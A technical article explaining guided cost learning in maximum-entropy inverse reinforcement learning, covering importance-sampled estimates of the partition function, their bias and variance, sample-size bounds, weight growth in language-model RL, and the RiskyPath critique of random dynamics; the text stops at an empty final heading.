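# Guided cost learning: estimating the partition function in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

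## Inferring a cost from demonstrations, and why the partition function is the obstacle

Guided cost learning takes recorded examples of a task done well and infers a numerical cost that would explain them. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) introduced it in *Guided Cost Learning* for robots that have to learn a movement when nobody can supply a physical model of the task or a formula for success. It is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, also called inverse optimal control.

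The vocabulary comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. A taxi driver crossing a city is always on some road segment (the state) and picks a turn at each junction (the action). The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action, which here is the street map. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions. A trajectory, written τ, is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the task, such as the driver's complete route. A cost function scores how undesirable a trajectory is, usually by adding up a cost for each step; many papers instead use a reward, which is the cost with its sign flipped. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that keeps a given cost low. In the inverse problem, the cost is unknown and must be inferred from demonstrations, which are trajectories produced by an expert.

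Inferring the expert's cost can help a program handle situations the expert never demonstrated, where it has no actions to copy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. If the robot has only learned to turn right at a particular junction, it does not know what to do at a junction the expert never visited. If it has learned that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a sensible route anywhere on the map. Such a cost can be hard to write by hand. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) notes that even putting a peg into a hole takes a non-trivial reward function when the input is camera images.

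Demonstrations do not determine a unique cost. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes a useless cost of zero everywhere, which makes every route optimal, including the demonstrated one. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every cost leaves the best route unchanged. Other differences, as Gleave and Toyer point out, do change the best policy, but perhaps only in states that no demonstration reached. A method can therefore learn a cost that reproduces the expert's behavior on the demonstrated task but misleads anyone who reuses it from a new starting point.

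### The maximum-entropy model

Real experts are also inconsistent. Two drivers take different routes between the same two points, and no single cost worth having makes both routes strictly the best. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by treating the expert as random but biased toward low cost. In the notation of guided cost learning, where θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the cost c_θ, the expert produces trajectory τ with probability

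p_θ(τ) = exp(−c_θ(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−c_θ(τ)) over all possible trajectories.

The partition function Z makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over trajectories, or an integral when states and actions are continuous. Trajectories of equal cost are equally probable, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7. This form of the model fits tasks in which each action has only one possible outcome.

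The name comes from how Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula. Their cost was a weighted sum of features of a route, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of left turns. Many distributions over routes have the same average features as the demonstrations. They chose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads its probability most evenly and so adds no preference that the data do not require. That distribution has the exponential form above. The argument requires a cost that is linear in its features. According to Gleave and Toyer, it does not hold for a neural network, although fitting the same formula still appears to work well in practice.

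We can see how the model behaves in a world with only three trajectories, A, B and C, whose costs are 1, 2 and 4.

| Trajectory | Cost | exp(−cost) | Probability | Probability if C's cost drops to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.368 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| B | 2 | 0.135 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| C | 4 | 0.018 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Sum (Z) | | 0.52 | | |

The last column shows that lowering the cost of C from 4 to 1 raises Z from 0.52 to 0.87 and reduces the probability of A from 0.71 to 0.42, even though A's cost is unchanged. Because Z includes every trajectory, the probability of a demonstration depends on the cost of everything else the expert could have done, as well as on its own cost.

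The competition also rules out the useless all-zero cost in most cases. That cost would give A, B and C probability one third each, so the costs in the table better explain an expert who mostly takes A. Some ambiguity remains, because adding 5 to all three costs multiplies Z by exp(−5) and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### The likelihood and its gradient

Fitting the model means choosing θ so that the demonstrations come out as probable as possible, or equivalently so that their average negative log-probability is as small as possible. The negative logarithm of p_θ(τ) is c_θ(τ) + log Z, and log Z is the same for every demonstration. For N demonstrations τ_1 to τ_N the quantity to minimize is therefore

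L(θ) = (1/N) Σ c_θ(τ_i) + log Z,

the mean cost of the demonstrations plus the logarithm of the partition function. The two terms pull against each other. Making the demonstrations cheap reduces the first term, while making trajectories in general expensive reduces the second. Without log Z the fit would be worthless, because a cost of minus infinity everywhere would minimize what remained.

Gradient descent needs the derivative of L with respect to θ, and only log Z takes any work. Its derivative is (1/Z) · dZ/dθ. Differentiating exp(−c_θ(τ)) inside the sum brings down a factor of −dc_θ(τ)/dθ, so each trajectory contributes −dc_θ(τ)/dθ multiplied by exp(−c_θ(τ))/Z. That multiplier is just p_θ(τ), the probability of the trajectory under the model. Hence

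dL/dθ = (mean of dc_θ/dθ over the demonstrations) − (mean of dc_θ/dθ over trajectories drawn from p_θ).

A gradient descent step lowers the cost of the expert's demonstrated trajectories and raises the cost of trajectories that are likely under the current model. When the two averages are equal, the gradient is zero and learning stops.

Suppose ten demonstrations contain A six times, B three times and C once, and each of the three costs is a free parameter. The derivative for each cost is the demonstrated frequency minus the model's probability: 0.60 − 0.71 for A, 0.30 − 0.26 for B and 0.10 − 0.04 for C. The first descent step raises the cost of A, whose probability is too high, and lowers the other two costs. Later steps raise the cost of B again, because raising A's cost shifts probability onto B. Descent ends when the probabilities equal the frequencies, at costs of about 1.51, 2.20 and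 3.30, with L having fallen from 0.95 to 0.90. Costs of 5.51, 6.20 and 7.30 would fit the demonstrations equally well.

Ziebart and colleagues used a cost that is linear in the features, which reduces the gradient to the difference between the demonstrator's average feature totals and the totals expected under the model. Once these match, the model's policy performs as well as the demonstrator's, whatever weights the demonstrator puts on those features. This guarantee applies to the policy and holds even if the learned weights are quite different from the true ones.

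### Computing Z exactly, and where that stops working

The first term of the gradient is easy to compute because it averages over existing demonstrations. The second term averages over the model's own trajectories, which requires Z or some substitute for it.

Even a street map has too many trajectories to list. The road network around Pittsburgh that Ziebart and colleagues used had more than 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them, or about three per segment, so a route of 50 segments has roughly 3^50 variants, or 7 × 10^23. Dynamic programming can sum over the routes without listing them because they share parts. For example, if a trip has two stages with two options each, and all options meet in the middle, the sum of e^−cost over the four complete routes factors into (e^−a + e^−b)(e^−c + e^−d), where a and b are the costs of the first pair and c and d those of the second.

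In general, let Z(s) be the partition function for the part of the trip that starts in state s. Then

Z(s) = Σ exp(−c_θ(s, a)) · Z(s′), summed over the actions a available in s,

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. The computation sets Z to 1 at the end of the trip and works backward, one step at a time. For 50 steps in Pittsburgh that comes to some 45 million small operations. The ratio of one action's term to the whole of Z(s) is the probability that the model takes that action, and a second pass, forward from the start, turns these probabilities into the expected number of visits to each state. The visit counts supply the missing half of the gradient. In the taxi experiment Ziebart and colleagues still restricted the sum to a smaller class of reasonably good paths, mainly for speed.

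The algorithm published in this early work only approximates the visit frequencies, although later papers, including guided cost learning, describe the work as computing Z exactly. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) reported this in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Ziebart confirmed it to them. They supplied an exact forward-backward recursion, which learned better rewards in their experiments. Its running time grows with the square of the number of states and linearly with the number of actions. When all demonstrations are padded to the same length, it also grows linearly with that length. Z can therefore be computed exactly in practical time, provided that the states are few enough to list and the dynamics are known.

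A robot arm under torque control fails both conditions. In one of Finn and colleagues' simulated tasks, a seven-joint arm had to insert a peg, with its motor torques chosen 20 times a second for five seconds. A single trajectory contains 100 time steps and 700 torque values. The state has 26 dimensions: the joint angles, the positions of two points on the peg, and the velocities of all of these. Dividing each dimension into only ten intervals gives 10^26 cells. At a billion cells a second, one backward step of the recursion would take about three billion years, even without counting the choice of torques. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, gave this exponential growth with the dimension of the state space as the reason to look for an approximation.

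A faster computer would not help with the second condition, because the recursion requires s′, the state that follows from each action. When an arm presses a peg against a table or handles objects of unknown weight and friction, s′ is not known in advance, and the robot can find out what a torque does only by applying it.

Z is also hard to compute for a more basic reason. Gleave and Toyer show that, for a fixed starting state and deterministic dynamics, computing Z is equivalent to solving a control problem: −log Z is the minimum, over all policies, of average cost minus entropy. In the three-trajectory world, the model's average cost is 1.36 and its entropy is 0.71, and the difference of 0.65 equals −log 0.52. Knowing Z therefore means knowing how well the best (slightly randomized) policy can do under the current cost, and this value changes whenever θ changes.

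Apart from sampling, researchers before 2016 had two main ways to handle the partition function Z. One was Levine and Koltun's Laplace approximation, which replaces the total reward near each demonstration with a second-order expansion. The integral for Z then becomes Gaussian and has a closed form, but the approximation covers only trajectories close to the demonstration and requires known, deterministic dynamics. The other was to solve the control problem again after every cost update, which on a physical robot arm would mean relearning the whole movement for each small change to θ.

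Guided cost learning estimates Z from samples and trains the policy that generates them along with the cost. The robot runs its current policy a few times, and the method approximates the sum over all trajectories with a weighted average over these runs. The weights correct for how likely the policy is to produce each trajectory. Because the runs come from the physical system, the method doesn't need a model of the dynamics. The runs do need to include the trajectories that contribute most to Z. In the table above, missing A loses about 71 percent of the sum, while missing C loses less than 4 percent. Finn and colleagues therefore keep improving the policy against the current cost, so that it increasingly produces low-cost trajectories, and refit the cost each time new runs arrive. Older methods solved a full control problem at each step of cost learning. Guided cost learning instead updates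 the cost within a single policy-learning process, which produces both a cost function and a controller that can carry out the task.

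## Estimating the partition function from weighted samples

The weighted average that stands in for Z comes from a technique called importance sampling. Let q(τ) be the sampling distribution, from which the method draws its trajectories. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral gives

Z = ∫ exp(−c_θ(τ)) dτ = ∫ [exp(−c_θ(τ)) / q(τ)] q(τ) dτ.

The right-hand side is the average, under q, of the importance weight w(τ) = exp(−c_θ(τ))/q(τ). The estimate of Z is therefore the mean weight of M trajectories τ_1 to τ_M drawn from q:

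Ẑ = (1/M) Σ w_j.

A trajectory that q produces twice as often counts half as much each time. For the weighting to work, q must give some probability to every trajectory the model can produce.

In the world with three trajectories A, B and C, exp(−cost) was 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018. A sampler that picks each with probability one third gives them weights of 1.10, 0.41 and 0.05, which average to 0.52, the value of Z. An estimate from a single draw is just one of these weights, so it may be far from Z. If q is the model, with probabilities 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, every trajectory has a weight of 0.52 and one draw is enough. This sampler cannot be used at the start, because evaluating its density requires Z.

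With Ẑ in place of Z, the loss becomes the mean cost of the demonstrations plus log Ẑ. A change in θ changes each weight by dw_j/dθ = −w_j · dc_θ(τ_j)/dθ, so the gradient is

dL/dθ ≈ (1/N) Σ dc_θ(τ_i)/dθ − Σ w̃_j · dc_θ(τ_j)/dθ, where w̃_j = w_j / Σ w_k.

The first sum runs over the N demonstrations and the second over the M samples. The self-normalized weights w̃_j add up to one. The second term, which was an average over trajectories drawn from p_θ in the exact gradient, is now a weighted average over trajectories drawn from q. Gleave and Toyer derive the same ratio by writing the average of any function f under p_θ as the q-average of w·f divided by the q-average of w. The unknown constant appears in both q-averages and cancels.

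Some earlier methods did not divide by q. The average then estimates ∫ exp(−c_θ(τ)) q(τ) dτ, and the fitted model is proportional to q(τ) exp(−c_θ(τ)), so the cost describes only how the expert differs from the sampler. Finn and colleagues tested the unweighted version on a simulated point mass, with 40 demonstrations from four known Gaussian distributions. It recovered about the right mean trajectory but greatly overestimated the variance.

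### Bias in the estimate, the gradient and the logarithm

Ẑ is unbiased. Its average over repeated sampling equals Z for any number of samples, even one.

The weighted average in the gradient is biased but consistent, so its bias disappears as M grows. With M = 1, the single normalized weight is always 1, so the expected result is the plain average under q, with no correction. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, review a bound of 4ρ/M on both the bias and the mean squared error for functions with values between −1 and 1. Here ρ is the average squared weight after scaling the weights to have mean one, and it grows with the mismatch between q and p_θ. Once M is much larger than ρ, random error matters more than bias.

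The logarithm of Ẑ is too low on average. This follows from Jensen's inequality: the logarithm curves downward, so the average of the logs is below the log of the average. In the three-trajectory world, with the uniform sampler and a single draw, log Ẑ averages −1.23, whereas log Z is −0.65. *Learning Energy-Based Models by Diffusion Recovery Likelihood* (2020) gives the approximate size of the shortfall as Var(Ẑ)/(2Z²), which vanishes as samples accumulate. (An energy-based model has the same exponential form as p_θ.)

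Because log Ẑ is part of the loss, the estimated loss is also too low on average, and the demonstrations look more probable than they are. *Learning Energy-Based Models by Self-normalising the Likelihood* (2025) therefore treats the importance-sampled log-likelihood as an upper bound on the true one. The size of the error depends on θ, so gradient descent can lower the estimated loss either by improving the fit or by widening the gap between log Ẑ and log Z.

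Suppose trajectory A makes up six in ten demonstrations, but the samples include only B and C. Lowering the cost of A by one unit then reduces the estimated loss by 0.6 without changing Ẑ, so minimizing the estimated loss drives the cost of A down without limit. Once that cost is low, the model puts almost all its probability on A, and each further unit of reduction raises the true log Z by almost one unit and the true loss by almost 0.4.

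A flexible cost makes this easy. A neural network can lower the cost in a narrow region around the demonstrations and leave the cost of the sampled trajectories almost unchanged, while a cost with a few shared features would usually lower both. Finn and colleagues report that the objective frequently became unbounded with small batches, which is why they add demonstrations to the sample set. In regions with neither demonstrations nor samples, the estimated loss does not depend on the cost, so a spuriously low cost can persist there until a sample lands on it.

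The 2025 method removes the Jensen bias with one extra trainable number, b. For any b, log Z is at most b + Z·exp(−b) − 1, with equality when b = log Z. This bound is linear in Z, so an unbiased estimate of Z gives an unbiased estimate of the bound. However, the method doesn't correct for trajectories missing from the samples. With samples of only B and C, the cost of A could fall without limit under this objective too.

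### Variance and effective sample size

Both the bias and the random error depend on how unequal the weights are. Let g(τ) = w(τ)/Z = p_θ(τ)/q(τ) be the normalized weight, whose average under q is one. Its variance is the chi-square divergence between the model and the sampler:

χ²(p_θ||q) = average of (g − 1)² under q = ρ − 1, where ρ is the average of g² under q.

Since Ẑ/Z is the mean of M independent values of g, its variance is χ²/M. Substituting this into the approximation for the Jensen shortfall gives a bias in log Ẑ of about −χ²/(2M).

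Practitioners usually monitor the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones at hand:

ESS = (Σ w_j)² / Σ w_j².

The effective sample size (ESS) equals M when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. Sanz-Alonso and Wang relate it to the χ² divergence by dividing both sums in its formula by M and replacing the resulting averages with their expected values, which gives ESS ≈ M/ρ = M/(1 + χ²). The relative variance of Ẑ is then roughly 1/ESS − 1/M.

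The table applies these formulas to 100 draws in the three-trajectory world.

| Sampler's probabilities for A, B, C | ρ | ESS of 100 draws | Relative standard error of Ẑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 (the model) | 1.0 | 100 | 0% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.7 | 59 | 8% |
| 0.04, 0.26, 0.70 | 12.7 | 8 | 34% |

In practice, ρ is unknown, and the program computes the ESS from the same samples it is meant to assess. Ten draws from the sampler in the last row have a 66 percent chance of missing A. If they consist of three Bs and seven Cs, Ẑ is 0.17, about a third of the true value, and the computed ESS is 3.7, although M/ρ is only 0.8. A low ESS is therefore a reliable warning, but a high one may mean either that q covers the model well or that the samples do not yet include the trajectories that matter most.

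### How many samples are enough

The variance gives a sufficient number of samples, but this number is often larger than necessary because rare, enormous weights can dominate the variance. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that about exp(KL(p_θ||q)) samples are both necessary and sufficient, provided that log g stays close to its average over trajectories drawn from the model, which is KL(p_θ||q).

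For the partition function the two halves read as follows, with all probabilities on the right taken under p_θ.

- With M = exp(KL + t) samples, the average of |Ẑ/Z − 1| is at most exp(−t/4) + 2√P(log g > KL + t/2).
- With M = exp(KL − t) samples, the probability that Ẑ reaches (1 − δ)Z is at most exp(−t/2) + P(log g ≤ KL − t/2)/(1 − δ).

Both bounds become small once t is several times the typical fluctuation of log g. The threshold is exponential because a typical trajectory of the model has a normalized weight near exp(KL), so the sampler produces such trajectories about exp(KL) times less often than the model does. A set of fewer than about exp(KL) draws will usually contain none of them, and Ẑ will usually be too low. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that about this many draws are necessary by estimating the average of the constant function 1, which is the same problem as estimating Z.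 A second theorem gives the same threshold for self-normalized averages, and hence for the gradient.

The KL criterion never requires more samples than the variance criterion. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, uses the general inequality KL ≤ log(1 + χ²), so exp(KL) is at most ρ. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, compared the two criteria for samplers of rare events in noisy systems and found that, as the noise shrank, both gave the same growth rates for the required sample size.

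Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, study how many samples are needed to estimate Z to within a factor of 1 ± ε. About χ²/ε² are enough when χ² is finite. If only a bound on the KL divergence is known, the number can be exponential in KL/ε, and they prove matching lower bounds for the worst cases. Estimating Z to within 10 percent can therefore take far more than exp(KL) samples when the weights have heavy tails.

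Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a program cannot safely stop sampling just because the estimated variance looks small. For any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which a program using this test will very probably have stopped. Since some problems need arbitrarily many samples, the test must be wrong for some of them. The guaranteed sample size is about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem alone would not matter in practice. More worrying is their numerical example, which used tosses of a fair coin to estimate a quantity for a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, with 100 tosses per sample. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small from the start, but a comparison with the known answer showed that this was a false sign of convergence.

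They propose checking instead that the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated runs, falls below a threshold such as 0.01. They also give a counterexample, in which half of the target's probability is on a single point that the sampler almost never hits. A more basic problem on a robot is that the largest of M weights is at least 1/M of the total, so a set of fewer than 100 trajectories can never pass at that threshold.

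### An illustration with 100 steps

The threshold is exponential in the KL divergence, which adds up over the steps of a trajectory. In a hypothetical example, a trajectory consists of 100 independent numbers, one per step. Each number is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and its mean is m under the model and 0 under the sampler. Each step adds m²/2 to the KL divergence and multiplies ρ by exp(m²).

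| Offset m | KL | exp(KL) | Standard deviation of log g | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1 | exp(1) ≈ 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 90 | 3 | exp(9) ≈ 8,100 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 270,000 | 5 | exp(25) ≈ 7 × 10^10 |

An offset of 0.3 standard deviations would be hard to notice in any single step. Over 100 steps, about 90 samples suffice for this offset by the KL criterion, while an offset of 0.5 requires about 270,000. Based on the variance, a relative standard error of 10 percent takes far more samples, about 810,000 for the smaller offset and 7 trillion for the larger. The number of samples also grows quickly with trajectory length. Going from 100 steps to 200 squares exp(KL), so the 90 samples become 8,100.

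In this example, 90 draws is best read as the point where the estimate begins to be of some use, because log g varies widely around 4.5, with a standard deviation of 3. Half of Z comes from trajectories whose normalized weight exceeds 90. The sampler produces one of these in about 740 draws, so a set of 90 contains one only 11 percent of the time. Otherwise, Ẑ averages about half of Z. Even with 36,000 draws, about 15 percent of Z comes from trajectories so rare that the sampler produces only one of them on average. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that the estimate converges exactly when the normalized weight of a trajectory drawn from the target becomes negligible compared with M. If the fluctuations of log g grow without limit, M must exceed exp(KL) by a factor that grows faster than they do.

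Real trajectories have more than one number per step. For the simulated peg-insertion arm, an offset of 0.3 in each of the 700 torque values would give a KL divergence of 31.5 and a threshold of about 5 × 10^13 samples. To keep the threshold at 90 samples, the offset could be at most about 0.11.

Even in Finn and colleagues' simple point-mass task, the KL divergence between the learned and true trajectory distributions was 230.66 summed over 100 steps, though they described the two as "very close". That number compares the learned behavior with the expert's, not the sampler with the current model, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But if KL(p_θ||q) were that large, an accurate estimate of Z would need about 10^100 samples. Two distributions can have similar means and variances and still differ far too much for importance sampling, so a good policy is not evidence that the estimate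 of Z was accurate.

### Why a narrow sampler is dangerous

The example above moved the sampler off center. A sampler can also have the right center and the wrong width, and the two directions of error are far from equivalent. Let the target be a single Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the sampler a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s². The average squared weight is the integral of p²/q, whose integrand is proportional to

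exp(−x² + x²/(2s²)).

If s² is greater than 1/2, the first term dominates, the integral converges and ρ = s²/√(2s² − 1). If s² is 1/2 or less, the integrand does not shrink for large x, and the variance of the weights is infinite. That threshold corresponds to a sampler standard deviation of about 0.71, against 1 for the target. By contrast, a sampler of the correct width has ρ = exp(m²), which is finite for every offset m and only about 55 when the sampler is two standard deviations off center.

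An estimate can still be good when its variance is infinite. At s² = 1/2 the KL divergence is just 0.15, and in one dimension a moderate number of draws will usually give a good answer. Very rarely the estimate will be far off, which makes the variance infinite. For such cases Sanz-Alonso suggests an effective sample size based on the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights. A sampler that is much too narrow still does badly by this criterion. With a quarter of the correct standard deviation, it needs about 450 samples, compared with about 7 for a sampler of the correct width that is two standard deviations off center, and only 2 or 3 for one that is four times too wide. Sanz-Alonso gives a more extreme comparison, in which a sampler whose variance is a billion times too large does about as well by the KL criterion as one whose variance is 25 times too small.

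Guided cost learning draws its samples from a policy that it trains for low cost, and such a policy tends to become narrow. Whether the sampling distribution q stays wide enough depends on which direction of the KL divergence training minimizes and how much randomness the objective preserves.

### The same growth in language-model training

Language models are a recent and much larger test of trajectory weights. A language model writes a text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, so a text of T tokens is a trajectory of T steps. In reinforcement learning, the texts often come from a slightly older copy of the model being trained. To correct for the difference between the two models, the training program can divide the new model's probability for each token by the old model's, and weight the text by the product of these ratios. Both models' probabilities are known and add up to one,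 so there is no partition function to estimate. The weights still multiply over the steps, as they do in guided cost learning.

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) measures the running product during training and finds that the standard deviation of its logarithm grows in proportion to √t, where t is the position in the text. The standard deviation in the Gaussian example grows the same way, as m√t. If the log weights are roughly Gaussian, this growth means that ρ increases exponentially with length.

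Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, observed the consequences in a 7-billion-parameter model that was learning to solve competition mathematics problems from texts generated by a copy up to ten updates old. The effective sample size, as a share of the batch, declined and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the two copies then jumped, and reward and test accuracy fell sharply. This happened even though the researchers capped each text's weight at 8, which had delayed collapse the longest among the caps and filters they tried. Their remedy leaves the weights as unequal as before, but it includes shrinking the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size, so that a few dominant texts cannot move the model very far.

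Capping weights, usually called clipping or truncation, reduces their variance but introduces bias. In the Gaussian example with m = 0.3 and 100 steps, capping the normalized weight at 8 reduces its variance from about 8,100 to 1.4. It also reduces its average from 1 to 0.32, and drawing more samples doesn't correct this bias. A fixed cap also clips more as texts grow longer. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* reports that a fixed range of 0.5 to 5 clips a growing share of tokens at later positions, while a range that widens with position keeps the share at about 5 to 10 percent.

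Another approach replaces the product with its geometric mean, the T-th root. According to *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), this keeps the variance from exploding but brings the ratios closer together as the text gets longer, so the clipping range has to shrink like 1/√t. The resulting weight no longer fully corrects for the sampler, and *VESPO* (2026) notes that its bias depends on the length of the text.

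In cost learning, clipping would reduce the weights of trajectories to which the current cost function assigns low cost but which the sampler rarely produces, since these have the largest weights. Their cost most needs to rise, and capping their weights weakens the gradient that raises it. Clipping also lowers Ẑ, which adds to the existing downward bias of log Ẑ.

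## What the weights assume about the environment

The denominator of the importance weight exp(−c_θ(τ))/q(τ) is the probability of a whole run, which depends on both the policy and how the arm, the peg and the table respond. That response is unknown, so q(τ) cannot be computed directly. The weight can still be computed if the model contains the same unknown factor, because the factor then cancels.

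Let P(s′|s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and π(a|s) the probability that the policy chooses a in s. The environment's share of a trajectory's probability is

D(τ) = P(s_1) · Π P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t),

the probability of the starting state times those of all the transitions. The policy produces the trajectory with probability

q(τ) = D(τ) · Π π(a_t|s_t).

Suppose the model has the same factor:

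p_θ(τ) = D(τ) · exp(−c_θ(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ D(τ) · exp(−c_θ(τ)).

The weight is the model without its constant Z, divided by the sampler:

w(τ) = [D(τ) · exp(−c_θ(τ))] / [D(τ) · Π π(a_t|s_t)]

w(τ) = exp(−c_θ(τ)) / Π π(a_t|s_t).

The weight then depends only on the cost and the policy's action probabilities. If a run costs 2 and the policy chose its three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the weight is e^(−2)/(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.135/0.09 = 1.5, regardless of the table's friction. D(τ) also cancels when the samples come from several policies, because they all act in the same environment and D(τ) factors out of their average density.

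Equation 1 of the 2016 paper has no dynamics factor, yet Finn and colleagues divide by the density of the whole trajectory, which in their method includes a fitted linear approximation of the dynamics. Taken literally, this leaves the dynamics factor, D(τ), in the denominator. A run containing a one-in-a-thousand accident would then weigh a thousand times as much as a run with the same cost and action probabilities in which that step was certain. Later papers include the factor explicitly. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) include the starting and transition probabilities and note that the formula simplifies when the dynamics are deterministic. If the starting state is also fixed, D(τ) is 1 for every trajectory the environment allows and 0 for the rest, so the two versions agree on all feasible trajectories.

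### The objection from random dynamics

The cancellation makes the weight computable in any environment, but the model may still describe an expert poorly. Gleave and Toyer argue in four steps that it does so in random environments.

1. For deterministic dynamics and a fixed start, the formula is exact for an expert who minimizes average cost minus entropy. By the recursion for Z(s), this expert takes action a in state s with probability exp(−c_θ(s, a)) · Z(s′)/Z(s). When these probabilities are multiplied along a trajectory, each Z cancels against the next, leaving exp(−c_θ(τ))/Z(s_1).
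2. For random dynamics, the model with D(τ) equals exp(−c_θ(τ) + log D(τ))/Z. An unlikely transition therefore acts like an extra cost of −log P, which is 0.69 for a coin toss and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million event. In effect, the modeled expert can buy a lucky outcome at that price.
3. No real expert can do this. If a transition has probability ε, no policy can produce a trajectory through it with a probability above ε, however low its cost.
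4. The model therefore expects the expert to take gambles that a real expert would refuse, and a cost fitted to a real expert's demonstrations has to compensate for the error.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the problem to the backward recursion. Let V(s) = log Z(s), so that a higher V means better prospects. With random dynamics, the model scores an action by

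−c_θ(s, a) + log(average of exp(V(s′)) over the possible next states),

whereas an expert who cares about average cost would use the plain average of V(s′). Exponentiating before averaging lets one very good outcome outweigh likely and terrible ones. Levine interprets this as giving the agent limited control over the dynamics, with a penalty for departing from the true ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise finds that the inferred transitions are biased toward favorable outcomes.

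### RiskyPath

Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with a four-state example called RiskyPath, simplified from Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis. A safe route leads through an intermediate state to a goal with a reward of 1. A shortcut leads directly to the goal half the time and otherwise to a trap with a reward of −100, so its average reward is −49.5. Reward is negative cost, so exp(−cost) becomes exp(reward). The table shows the model's predictions for an expert with these rewards and no discounting.

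| Route | Reward | D(τ) | D(τ) · exp(reward) | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.67 |
| Shortcut, reaches the goal | 1 | 0.5 | 1.36 | 0.33 |
| Shortcut, ends in the trap | −100 | 0.5 | 2 × 10^−44 | 5 × 10^−45 |

The modeled expert takes the shortcut one time in three and almost always reaches the goal, even though a coin toss decides the shortcut's outcome. Changing the trap's reward to minus one million would not deter this expert, because the trap already contributes almost nothing to Z.

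Discounting can make the shortcut the most probable route under the model. Suppose reaching the goal gives a single reward of 1, and each step of delay multiplies that reward by a discount factor γ. The lucky shortcut then has a return of 1 and the safe route a return of γ. The difference exceeds the 0.69 penalty for the coin toss when γ is below 0.31. Gleave and Toyer draw the same conclusion for a sufficiently small discount factor.

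Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, turned RiskyPath into a test for learning algorithms. In their version, a run lasts five steps and the goal gives a reward of 1 per step, so the lucky shortcut's total reward is one higher than the safe route's. If we count only these three routes, the model would take the shortcut 58 percent of the time under the true rewards. They trained the inverse reinforcement learning algorithms on demonstrations from an optimal policy, with 15 random seeds each. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning performed poorly, but a variant based on causal entropy did well, as did algorithms that score individual state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories.

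### Maximum causal entropy

The entropy of a trajectory has two parts, one from the environment's responses and one from the expert's choices. Maximizing their sum favors actions with uncertain outcomes for their own sake. In RiskyPath, the coin toss alone adds 0.69 to the entropy of the shortcut. Causal entropy leaves out the environment's part:

causal entropy = Σ average of −log π(a_t|s_t).

Each term conditions the action only on what the expert knows when choosing it, and not on states that come later. The maximum causal entropy model, from Ziebart's thesis, assumes that the expert minimizes average cost minus this entropy. Its recursion is

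Q(s, a) = −c_θ(s, a) + average of V(s′), with V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)) and π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

In RiskyPath the shortcut now has a value of −49.5, compared with 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 under the earlier model. The safe route has a value of 1, so the expert takes the shortcut with probability about 10^−22. The two models are identical when every action has only one outcome.

Levine derives the same recursion by holding the dynamics fixed and allowing only the policy to change. The same restriction applies in guided cost learning, where the policy controls only the actions. Training the policy for low cost and high action entropy leads it to the causal solution, but the weighted estimate is still an estimate of the optimistic Z.

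If the trap's reward is −3, a slightly random expert sometimes takes the shortcut, and the causal policy takes it 12 percent of the time. Even when the sampler is exactly this policy, its weights are 3.1 for the safe route, 22.8 for a lucky shortcut and 0.4 for an unlucky one. A lucky run therefore counts about 55 times as much as an unlucky run that began with the same action. Further policy training cannot even out these weights. The weights introduce an error here, because unweighted averages over this policy would give the correct gradient for the causal model.

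*Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) considers two remedies for random environments. One is to sample so heavily that the data cover all possible outcomes, which is hard when there are many states and actions. The other, which it proposes, is to adopt the causal model, estimate the dynamics and build them into the reward. This loses one advantage of the cancellation, which is that the program can work without a model of the environment.

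### What the fitted cost identifies

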